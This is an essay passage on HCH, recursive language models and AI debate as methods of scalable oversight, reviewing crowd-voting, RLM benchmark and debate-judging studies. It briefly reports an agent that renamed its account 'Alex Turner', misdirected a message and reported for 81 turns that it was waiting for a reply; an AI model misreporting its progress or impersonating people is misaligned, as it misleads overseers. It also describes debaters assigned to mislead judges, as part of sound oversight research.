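In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have been right about 98% of the time. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

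The majority vote in Manrique and colleagues' study beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points higher than the average model. Without an answer key, one would have done better to take the vote than to choose a model at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true if one already knows which model is best, but finding that out took an answer key.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers but can't find them by voting. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

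Shared mistakes can have quite different causes. Of the ten hardest questions, two asked about a particular government resolution that the prompt didn't include. Another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On two others, the right answer was "both" or "none", but every model chose a more specific answer.

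Only some of these causes are specific to language models. A lawyer without the resolution would be stuck too, just as Ought's judges were when the quotations didn't reveal the activists' ages. Lawyers would be more likely than models to differ in whether they had heard of the recent ruling. The result should also apply to people if workers fail together because the task leaves out something they need, but it may not if they fail together because they learned from the same texts.

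### Asking one person twice

Psychologists have studied what happens when one person answers the same question more than once. The largest study, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), analysed about 1.2 million guesses from competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. For three years, the chain invited visitors to guess the number of objects in a large container for a prize of €100,000. Roughly 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

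They split each guess into the true value and three kinds of error, on a logarithmic scale:

- **Shared bias**, μ, which is the same for everyone.
- **Personal bias**, which stays with one person from guess to guess and has variance τ² across people.
- **Momentary noise**, which changes each time and has variance σ².

Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging different people's guesses also removes their personal biases. Neither removes the bias they share. If μ is the shared bias, τ² the variance of the personal biases and σ² the variance of the noise, the expected squared error is μ² + τ² after unlimited guesses from one person and μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T after one guess from each of T people. The two are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ².

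Personal bias turned out to have about twice the variance of momentary noise, so T is about 1.5. In other words, an unlimited number of guesses from one person is worth about as much as guesses from one and a half people. (In the order people really made them, the guesses also improved with time, and the figure rose to between 1.6 and 2.1.)

Waiting between guesses seemed to help. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. But people chose when to guess again and could talk to others in between. Vul and Pashler had found a similar benefit from a three-week delay in a smaller experiment with general-knowledge questions, but *Measuring the crowd within again*, a pre-registered replication of that experiment, did not.

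Practice can remove the benefit of asking the same person again. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) reports an experiment in which people briefly saw between 50 and 100 asterisks and estimated how many there were. Without practice, averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people became much better at the task and also gave nearly the same estimate each time. Averaging their own answers then no longer helped, but averaging across different people still did.

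Crowds of different people can also be badly wrong. In 2015 the casino's container held 22,186 objects, but the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses, the average best suited to such data, was 41,278. About half of the individual guesses were closer to the true number. With a shared bias that large, adding more people's guesses would have made no difference.

### What copies of one human lose

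Like Ben, the copies in ideal HCH all give the same answer to the same question. Their per-step success rate p can therefore only be the share of questions that the person gets right, whereas Anna's p is her chance of being right on any given question, which a vote can raise. On any single question, either every copy is right or every copy is wrong, so the voting threshold of one half doesn't apply to such a tree.

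One could define HCH so that the copies vary as much as a real person does from one moment to the next. The casino results suggest that this would add little, since even an unlimited number of such copies would be worth only about one and a half different people. Training the person first, to make every copy more skilled, might also reduce that variation.

This weakens one familiar argument for HCH, that a tree with millions of nodes must be wise in the way a crowd is. When Galton averaged about 800 visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox in 1906, the result was within a pound of the truth. The visitors were different people, so their personal biases partly cancelled out. Averaging guesses from copies of one visitor would not have removed that visitor's bias, because every copy would have shared it.

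Arguments from the division of labour depend less on workers making different mistakes. A copy who spends an hour looking up train fares saves another copy that hour, whether or not they think alike. Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations as a reason to expect ten copies to outperform one, but a company benefits both from splitting up its work and from employing people who know different things and notice different problems. HCH keeps only the first advantage. Copies would share their goals, as Wei Dai pointed out, but they would also overlook the same things.

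In the wedding question, if the person at the top forgets to mention that two of the travellers are children, every copy at the top will forget it too, and running the whole tree a hundred times will give the wrong fare every time. A different person at the top might have remembered the children.

Copies can still produce different answers to different questions. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes an experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people for the year of a historical event, then told them to assume their answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was usually closer to the truth. In HCH, one copy could work out the cost of the train journey, another could list what the family would have to enter on the booking form, and a third could look for reasons why the total might be wrong. The form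 asks for each traveller's age, so the second copy might reveal the missing information. But a blind spot may also affect whoever has to think of these questions.

Repeated calls to one model match HCH more closely here than a crowd does, because every call comes from the same training. They still give a somewhat too favourable picture of HCH, because their answers can vary from call to call, while ideal copies would all give the same answer. MAKER's voting required that variation. Trees that combine several models more closely resemble a team of colleagues with similar educations.

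Human overseers, however, would be different people, so results from crowds may transfer to a real team of overseers even where they fail for HCH. If voting among crowdworkers catches a certain kind of mistake, that supports having several people check an AI's work, but copies of any one of those people might still miss it.

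## Models that call themselves on long texts: context and memory

Voting requires every worker to be able to read the whole question. When the material behind a question is too long for that, it has to be divided among the workers. For the book summaries, a simple program cut each novel into short passages. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose how to divide the material. Their system is closer to HCH than a pipeline with a fixed split, because the workers write their own subquestions.

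### How a recursive language model reads

A recursive language model, or RLM, is an ordinary language model with a programming environment around it. It answers a question about a long text in five steps:

1. A program stores the text as a variable in the environment. The model receives the question, the text's length and instructions for reaching it, but not the text itself.
2. The model writes a few lines of code, for example to print the first 500 characters or search for a word.
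3. The environment runs the code and returns the output, cutting it short if it is long.
4. The code can also send a piece of the text to a fresh call, with a question about it. A short loop can do this for a thousand pieces and store the answers in new variables, so the top-level call doesn't have to read them all.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until it gives a final answer, either in its own words or by naming a variable that contains it.

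The variable lets a worker pass on a piece of text without reading it, as pointers do in Ought's version of strong HCH.

In one run, GPT-5 had to answer a question using 1,000 documents containing 8.3 million tokens. The question described a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and asked who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after the stew. GPT-5 searched for "festival" and "beauty pageant", as well as "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "La Union", a Philippine province, neither of which appears in the question. The search found a promising article, and a new call read it and found the winner's name. Two more calls checked the answer, which was right. The run cost 8 cents. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 415 hours to read all the documents.

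### The tasks and the scores

Zhang and colleagues mainly used four tasks:

- **CodeQA** has 50 multiple-choice questions about software projects of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- **BrowseComp+** has 150 questions like the one about the festival, each with 1,000 documents.
- **OOLONG** has 50 questions about long lists of trivia questions, 131,000 tokens per list. The worker has to decide what kind of answer each trivia question wants, such as a place or a number, and then count. Nearly every line matters.
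- **OOLONG-Pairs** has 20 questions about shorter lists of 32,000 tokens. Each asks for every pair of users whose entries meet some condition, and the answer can run to thousands of pairs.

They compared RLMs with giving the model the whole text, and with a "compaction" agent that reads the text in order and summarises whenever its context fills up. They also tested coding agents. In the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5 handled the top-level call and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the subcalls, so the workers in that tree were not all copies of one model. The other main model was Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from Alibaba.

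| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole text | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5, compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5, RLM depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5, RLM depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5, RLM depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5, RLM depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
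| Qwen3-Coder, whole text | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, compaction | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 | 41.5 |

(The tasks use different scoring rules, so the averages are only a rough guide.)

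A model at depth 0, which can write code but can't call itself, gets most of the average improvement over reading the whole text. With GPT-5 and the text in a file, OpenCode, a coding agent not designed as an RLM, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp+ and 64.0 on CodeQA, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Keeping the text outside the model didn't always help by itself, since GPT-5's OOLONG score fell from 44.0 to 36.0 at depth 0 and rose to 56.0 only when it could make subcalls. Subcalls mattered most when the answer depended on judging nearly every line.

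At depth 1, an average GPT-5 run cost a modest 11 cents (CodeQA) to 99 cents (BrowseComp+), although a few runs in which the model had difficulty cost far more. A single reading of an OOLONG list cost 6 cents with Qwen3-Coder and 14 with GPT-5. But an RLM run on the same task cost 61 cents with Qwen3-Coder and 43 with GPT-5, because Qwen3-Coder made about 500 subcalls in an average successful run. It made that many even though Zhang and colleagues had added a warning to its instructions. Without the warning, which GPT-5 didn't need, it made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

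### Depth helps one model and hurts another

When the depth setting is above 1, a subcall gets its own programming environment and can divide its piece again. The setting is a limit, so a run allowed three levels may use only one.

Increasing the recursion depth from 1 to 3 raised GPT-5's average score from 66.8 to 71.0 but lowered Qwen3-Coder's from 43.0 to 41.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors. In the depth-1 runs, Qwen3-Coder made far more of these errors than GPT-5, even when it got the right answer. At greater depth, the subcalls also write code and can fail in the same way.

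This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all of the scores. Qwen3-Coder got six fewer CodeQA questions right at depth 3 than at depth 1 and lost 16 points on OOLONG, but it got 36 more BrowseComp+ questions right. If every question counted equally, instead of every task, Qwen3-Coder would have scored higher at depth 3. GPT-5's gain came entirely from the 20 questions in OOLONG-Pairs, and its average on the other three tasks fell from 69.8 to 69.3.

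The difference between tasks may depend on how much damage one failed call can do. In BrowseComp+, one call that finds the right document can be enough. In OOLONG, a failed call leaves a hole in the count. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, give a formula that separates these cases. If every piece has to come back right, the accuracy of the whole tree is at least

a^L × c^d.

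Here a is the chance that one piece is answered correctly, L is the number of pieces, c is the chance that one level of combining keeps the answer right, and d is the depth. If every piece has to be right, with a = 0.99 and perfect combining, accuracy is 37% for 100 pieces and 13% for 200. If only one piece matters and the combining is reliable, accuracy stays at 99% however long the text is. The formula doesn't support Roy and colleagues' claim that accuracy falls only as a power of the text's length even when every piece has to be right, because the number of pieces grows in proportion to the length. The formula also underestimates accuracy on many OOLONG questions, since a few wrong labels rarely change which category is the most common.

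A team at Apple repeated three of the four tasks at depths 0 and 1. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, found that subcalls helped Qwen3-Coder on all three and hurt GPT-5 on two. On CodeQA, both models moved in the opposite direction from the one Zhang and colleagues had reported:

| CodeQA score | Depth 0 | Depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues | 58.0 | 62.0 |
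| GPT-5, Alizadeh and colleagues | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Alizadeh and colleagues | 53.8 | 59.8 |

Fifty questions are too few for either team's result to be strong evidence about whether subcalls help on this task. I would put little weight on the smaller differences between depths.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried using the extra calls to repeat the task. They ran eight attempts without subcalls and selected one by agreement, stated confidence and length. GPT-5 scored 74.1 on CodeQA this way, compared with 59.5 for a single run with subcalls. The team matched only the elapsed time, and eight attempts use far more computing than one. Like MAKER's voting, the method needs attempts that differ.

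### Taking the splitting away from the model

Syntax errors affect a worker's ability to run the tree, which is separate from its ability to answer a small question. Roy and colleagues tested the two separately by having a fixed program split the text and combine the answers. The model only chose a type of task from a menu and answered questions about pieces that fitted in its context. This method beat the ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 combinations of model and task, and was three to four times as fast. Average gains were up to 21.9 points for the weakest group of models and up to 18.6 for the middle group.

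Small models could therefore answer many of the pieces but had trouble organising the work. If an experiment uses the same small model for both, we could overestimate how much ability the lower nodes need.

Models can be taught some of the organising. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model, working at the top of a tree. Qwen3-8B's scores as an RLM improved by a median of 28%, although the examples came from unrelated tasks. They also gave GPT-5.2 a set of hard reasoning problems made of linked subproblems. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% as an RLM with hints on how to divide the problems. On the mathematical problems, it solved 26.0% alone, 5.6% as an RLM without hints, and 32.0% as an RLM with hints. The relay players also had little practice at dividing work, and these results suggest that training might have helped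 them more than extra turns.

### A reproduction with long waits

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) repeated part of the work with two newer open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The tasks were OOLONG and S-NIAH, which hides one fact in a lot of irrelevant text.

| Task and model | Whole text | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
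| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 is at most three questions in any row. DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is misleading because the model found the answers but gave them in long explanations that the scoring program rejected. The clearest result is Kimi K2's fall from 86.6 to 60.0 on OOLONG. The texts had at most 65,536 tokens, which Kimi K2 could read directly, so dividing them only created more chances for error. Alizadeh and colleagues likewise found that RLMs often did worse than the plain model on texts shorter than 131,000 tokens.

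Recursion changed response time much more than accuracy. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question when it read the text directly, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Running subcalls at the same time, which Zhang and colleagues' own version did not do, could avoid some of this delay, but some of it came from unnecessary work. On one OOLONG question at depth 2, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes writing out and rechecking steps, then gave an essay instead of the short answer.

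In other cases, Kimi K2 returned the line of code that would have printed the answer instead of the answer itself. When an S-NIAH question asked about "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 gave 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, although the text was not about physics. Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model lose track of the text. Alternatively, one of the calls may have received the question without the passage, and a physicist given only the question might have answered the same way.

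### What depth adds in theory

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that the number of levels greatly affects what such a tree could do in principle. Suppose each worker has a page that holds 1,000 words. A worker who delegates has to pause, and the system must store its page until the answer comes back. If no more than three pages are ever open at once, including paused ones, the job never requires more than 3,000 words of notes at a time. One worker with a page three times as long could do it alone, replacing old notes with summaries along the way. Without a limit on depth, the paused pages can together hold far more than any single page.

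Let S be the length of the page, which has to be at least as long as the input. Yang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- With no subcalls and no summarising, a model can solve any problem that takes about S steps, and none that takes much more than S².
- With a fixed limit on depth, it can solve any problem that needs about S units of memory, even if the number of steps is much larger. Summarising within a single context achieves exactly the same.
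- With unlimited depth, it can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps.

If the page grows as a fixed power of the input length, these correspond to P, PSPACE and EXP. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* also reached EXP, by a similar method.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Paused pages are stored outside the model without using any of its context, and the number of calls and the time are unlimited. The depth of the calls may have to grow exponentially. The proofs also construct an idealised model that carries out every step correctly, so they show that a suitable model exists, but not that training would produce one.

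The theory also requires the input to fit on the page, which excludes the main use of RLMs. A depth-1 RLM that searches 8 million tokens has access to material that no single page could hold, so its advantage over compaction doesn't contradict the theory. Yang and colleagues note that recursion shortens the working that a worker has to keep in view, but not what the worker has to read.

They tested this on the board game Go, using a four-by-four board. They trained the same small network in three ways to reproduce an exact solver's search. One version wrote everything in a single context, one erased old working and kept summaries, and one used recursive calls. On searches longer than any in training, the single-context version reproduced the full search 1.0% of the time, the summarising version 5.6% and the recursive version 38.5%. The recursive version's context never exceeded 54 tokens,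 compared with 595 for the summarising version and 16,356 for the single-context version.

Fifty-four tokens is about 40 words, which a person can read in ten seconds, so a person could do any one of these steps. The difficulty for a tree of people would be the number of steps and the mistakes they made in them.

### What a worker knows before the question arrives

GPT-5 found the festival quickly because its training had covered Filipino cooking. Every call to a current model can draw on very broad knowledge from training. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has training data up to June 2026. A live human node knows less overall but may know things that no training data contains, such as the ages of the children in the wedding question.

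In ideal HCH, every copy of Hugh knows what Hugh knows. If he has never heard of dinengdeng, no copy can suggest it as a search term. The copies could still search for "festival" and "beauty pageant", since those words are in the question, and then read more documents. Training Hugh in decomposition would therefore not be enough for some questions.

Prior knowledge can also mislead a worker, as the nuclear numbers show. People make this mistake too, for instance when they skim a text on a familiar subject and report what they expected to find.

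### What it can hold while working

Psychologists measure human working memory by how many separate items a person can keep in mind without notes. George Miller put the limit at about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four. An item can be a digit or a familiar phrase, so expertise lets people hold more information in the same number of items.

A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is much larger. TecAdmin lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models and 1.05 million for GPT-6.2. AI Central's *The Context Window* estimates that 1 million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

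But comparing four items with a million tokens exaggerates the difference. The context window is more like the papers on a person's desk than the thoughts in their head, because the person can look at a page again. What limits people is the time that reading takes:

| Text | Tokens | Reading time at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Window of the book-summarising GPT-3 | 2,048 | 6 minutes |
| What one person can read in Ought's 15 minutes | 5,000 | 15 minutes |
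| An OOLONG list | 131,000 | 6.5 hours |
| Window of Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 50 hours |

Models don't use all of their context window equally well. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, reports scores on a test where models must find several pieces of information hidden in a long text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but 26.3% at 1 million. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76% on the hardest version at 1 million tokens, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%.

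These figures go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models and judged that 44% had expired. One expired finding was that models have trouble with facts in the middle of a long context. Models still had trouble with questions that require combining two facts, though less than before.

How much of its context a model can use also depends on the task. The OOLONG-Pairs lists filled only about 12% of GPT-5's 272,000-token window, yet the model scored almost zero on them. Part of the problem was the length of the answers. In one Qwen3-Coder run, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. A person writing one pair every five seconds would need almost 12 hours to list them, but a short program can list them at once. People can write such a program too, so a fair comparison would give a human node the same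 tools as the model.

### What it keeps afterwards, and starting again

Live humans carry memories from one task to the next, as Ought's judges did, but a model call leaves the model unchanged. Anything a later call will use has to go into a file, a variable or the next prompt. AI Central's *The Memory Problem* describes one attempt to give models more lasting memory, a 2025 method called InfiniteICL that turns a text into questions and answers and trains the model on them. Developers have not widely adopted it.

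Restarting a model can also improve its answers. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers tests in which models did worse when the details of a task came over several messages than when they came in one prompt. The researchers recommend having the model summarise the requests and starting a new conversation from the summary. Subanswers in a tree may also arrive one at a time, so Ought's idea of giving the notes to a fresh worker may suit models better than people.

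Restarting doesn't remove a mistake that the worker would make again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of model agents, using Claude to annotate them. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again, as an imitated human would.

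### A person in an RLM

A person at the top of such a tree would avoid several of these failures. HCH nodes can ask each other questions in ordinary language, so a missing bracket wouldn't stop the work. Few people would submit a line of code as their answer. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder had the finished list in a variable after its first round of work, rebuilt it several times, and then typed out a different, wrong answer. A person would be more likely to remember that they had already finished.

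People also get impatient, which can be useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* discusses a failure in which an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Most people would have checked the address long before that. But impatience would be a disadvantage on OOLONG. One of its lists has 3,182 entries. At five seconds each, a person would need more than four hours to label them, and their attention would probably slip well before the end.

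Reading time also changes the shape of the tree. A text of 1 million tokens fits into a single call to Claude Fable 5.2, but people with 15 minutes each would need 200 nodes to read it. If each node returned 20 words, the top node would have 4,000 words of answers to read, slightly more than it could finish in 15 minutes, so the tree would need another level. A model can therefore handle many texts without the extra levels that people would need.

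Zhang and colleagues' explanation for Qwen3-Coder's trouble with depth would mostly not apply to people, who would not have to write code at every node. Errors would still multiply as in the formula from Roy and colleagues, and people would have more pieces to get right. People could also still leave something out of a subquestion, and every extra level would give them another chance to do so.

Even for models, the results on depth come from an older generation. TecAdmin lists GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026. In an Anthropic experiment described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. A model that can do this is unlikely to be held back by syntax errors as Qwen3-Coder was. But an operating system is easier to check than the answers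 to most questions people would want to ask HCH, because people can run it to see whether it works.

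## People and models judging the same debates

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to help people judge answers they can't test themselves. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

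Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

People and models can judge the same debates, which allows a fairly direct test of whether results from one apply to the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped people and gave mixed results for models. If that is right, experiments with model judges could understate how useful debate is to human overseers.

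### A judge and a parent node

A node in HCH that has asked a subquestion is in much the same position as a debate judge. It receives an answer without having done the work behind it, and must use the answer or reject it. Ought's 2019 trees, where a judge chose between an honest and a dishonest expert, were a kind of debate.

A debate judge hears from two systems more capable than itself, one of which is trying to mislead it, whereas in HCH the answer comes from a copy of the parent with the same abilities and goals. A parent also usually gets one answer with nobody arguing against it, which is closer to open consultancy, though the parent could ask another copy to look for faults.

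The parent also has more to do than the judge, since it writes the subquestions and combines the replies. In the wedding example, a perfect judge would have accepted €160 as the price of four full-fare return tickets, but the family would still have received bad advice.

### What earlier debates found

According to the review by Carro and colleagues, early experiments mostly used reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make human judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate hidden texts, and the debates helped both human and model judges.

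Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. So the earlier results may depend more on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked than on whether the judge was a person.

### When a weaker model can replace a person

Tests of debate often follow a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. A non-expert works with a more capable AI on a task that the non-expert can't do alone, and researchers check the result against an expert's judgment or an answer key. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022), in which people who could talk to a model did better than the model alone or people alone.

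People may have achieved that result without being good at spotting the model's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. Doing so would produce better results than either people or the model alone, without any real oversight.

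Experiments with people usually take weeks to set up. Sam Bowman, the first author of the 2022 experiment, argued the same year that a deliberately weakened model could sometimes play the non-expert, which would cut the time for testing a new method to a few hours. His argument requires two conditions:

- The weaker model can't solve the task alone, but is good enough to make a real attempt at the human's role.
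- The two models have different goals. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one should simply ask the stronger one for the answer and not try to oversee it.

Debate creates a conflict of goals by assigning one debater the wrong answer. But Bowman pointed out that relying on this limits the method to protocols with an explicit opponent. A commenter added that sandwiching was interesting because a person has to explain what they want, and that debates over multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. Bowman replied that he mainly wanted a fast way to try techniques that researchers could later adapt to people. On that view, success with model judges is a reason to run the human experiment and can't replace it.

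### One debater, two kinds of judge

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded exploratory research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each. In its first turn for the true statement, it mentioned that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976.

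The human judges were paid non-experts who agreed not to look anything up. Each person chose a statement, rated their confidence, read one debate and chose again. The team collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

In the main debate experiment, the number of people with the right answer rose from 38 to 53 out of 92 (41.3% to 57.6%). In consultancy, it fell from 41 to 39 out of 80. The consultant still made people more confident, raising their average rating from 57 to 73 out of 100.

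The final score of 53 out of 92 is weak evidence that the debate helped, since people who guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The changes of mind are better evidence, because 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer after the debate, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. With a consultant, people switched about equally often in both directions.

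People in two of the other experiments also judged a debate before they discussed it with anyone. With them included, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This is stronger evidence that debate helps people, but the gain is ten percentage points instead of sixteen.

The team also collected more than 75,000 judgments from eight models. Five were commercial models, and without any special instructions about what to believe, they did as follows:

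| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main experiment | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
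| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

(The counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages.)

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off. Its p-value was 0.044 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.068, so the evidence that debate hurt Claude Sonnet 4 is nearly as strong as the evidence that it helped GPT-5.2.

### Starting from 41% and starting from 85%

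The models began far more accurate than the people, probably because their training had covered most of the facts. This alone could produce much of the contrast in the paper's title. Let a be a judge's accuracy before the debate, c the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects, and l the share of its right answers that it loses. Its accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − l) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if a < c/(c + l).

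For the 92 people, c was 0.35 and l was 0.105, so the break-even point is about 77%. A judge who started at 85.3%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, and switched answers at those rates would have fallen to 81.5%. With the rates from all 324 people, the same judge would have fallen to 76.8%, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's actual score.

Many of these people's right answers must have been lucky guesses, so better-informed people would probably lose fewer of theirs. So although the calculation shows that judges who respond to arguments in the same way could produce both a rise from 41% and a fall from 85%, it doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates as well as a person would. Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, though each had only 14 to 30 mistakes to correct.

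All five models' final scores were more than 20 points above the people's. A model is the most accurate judge for these questions, but finding out whether debate would help people requires a judge that starts out knowing about as little as they do.

### Beliefs in a prompt

Carro and colleagues tried to create such judges. They had asked each person about a general belief, such as whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, and had balanced the groups so that about half the people were wrong. For the models, they wrote a belief into the prompt and told the model to judge only from that belief and the debate, not from its general knowledge. The prompt also allowed the model to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

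This lowered the five commercial models' accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, almost the same gain as the 324 people, and GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9%. The other three changed by less than two points. When GPT-5.2's assigned belief was false, debate lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6%.

If a person thinks supersonic airliners never existed, a mention of Concorde may teach them a fact they didn't know or remind them of one they had forgotten. GPT-5.2 presumably knows about Concorde and is following an instruction to act as if it didn't. Whether it changes its answer may depend on which part of the prompt it gives more weight. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect these conflicting instructions rather than real changes of belief.

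The commercial models therefore fail Bowman's condition that the stand-in can't do the task alone, and telling them to ignore what they know doesn't fully fix this. The three small open models had trouble with the other half of the condition, which is that the stand-in makes a real attempt at the human's role. All three became less accurate after the debates, and the order of the arguments strongly affected their answers. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal decision-makers, also suggests that smaller models have difficulty weighing competing arguments.

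The gap in ability between debater and judge was widest for people and the small models, and narrowest for the commercial models. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is intermediate. But the results for people and the small models moved in opposite directions even though both had wide gaps, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation.

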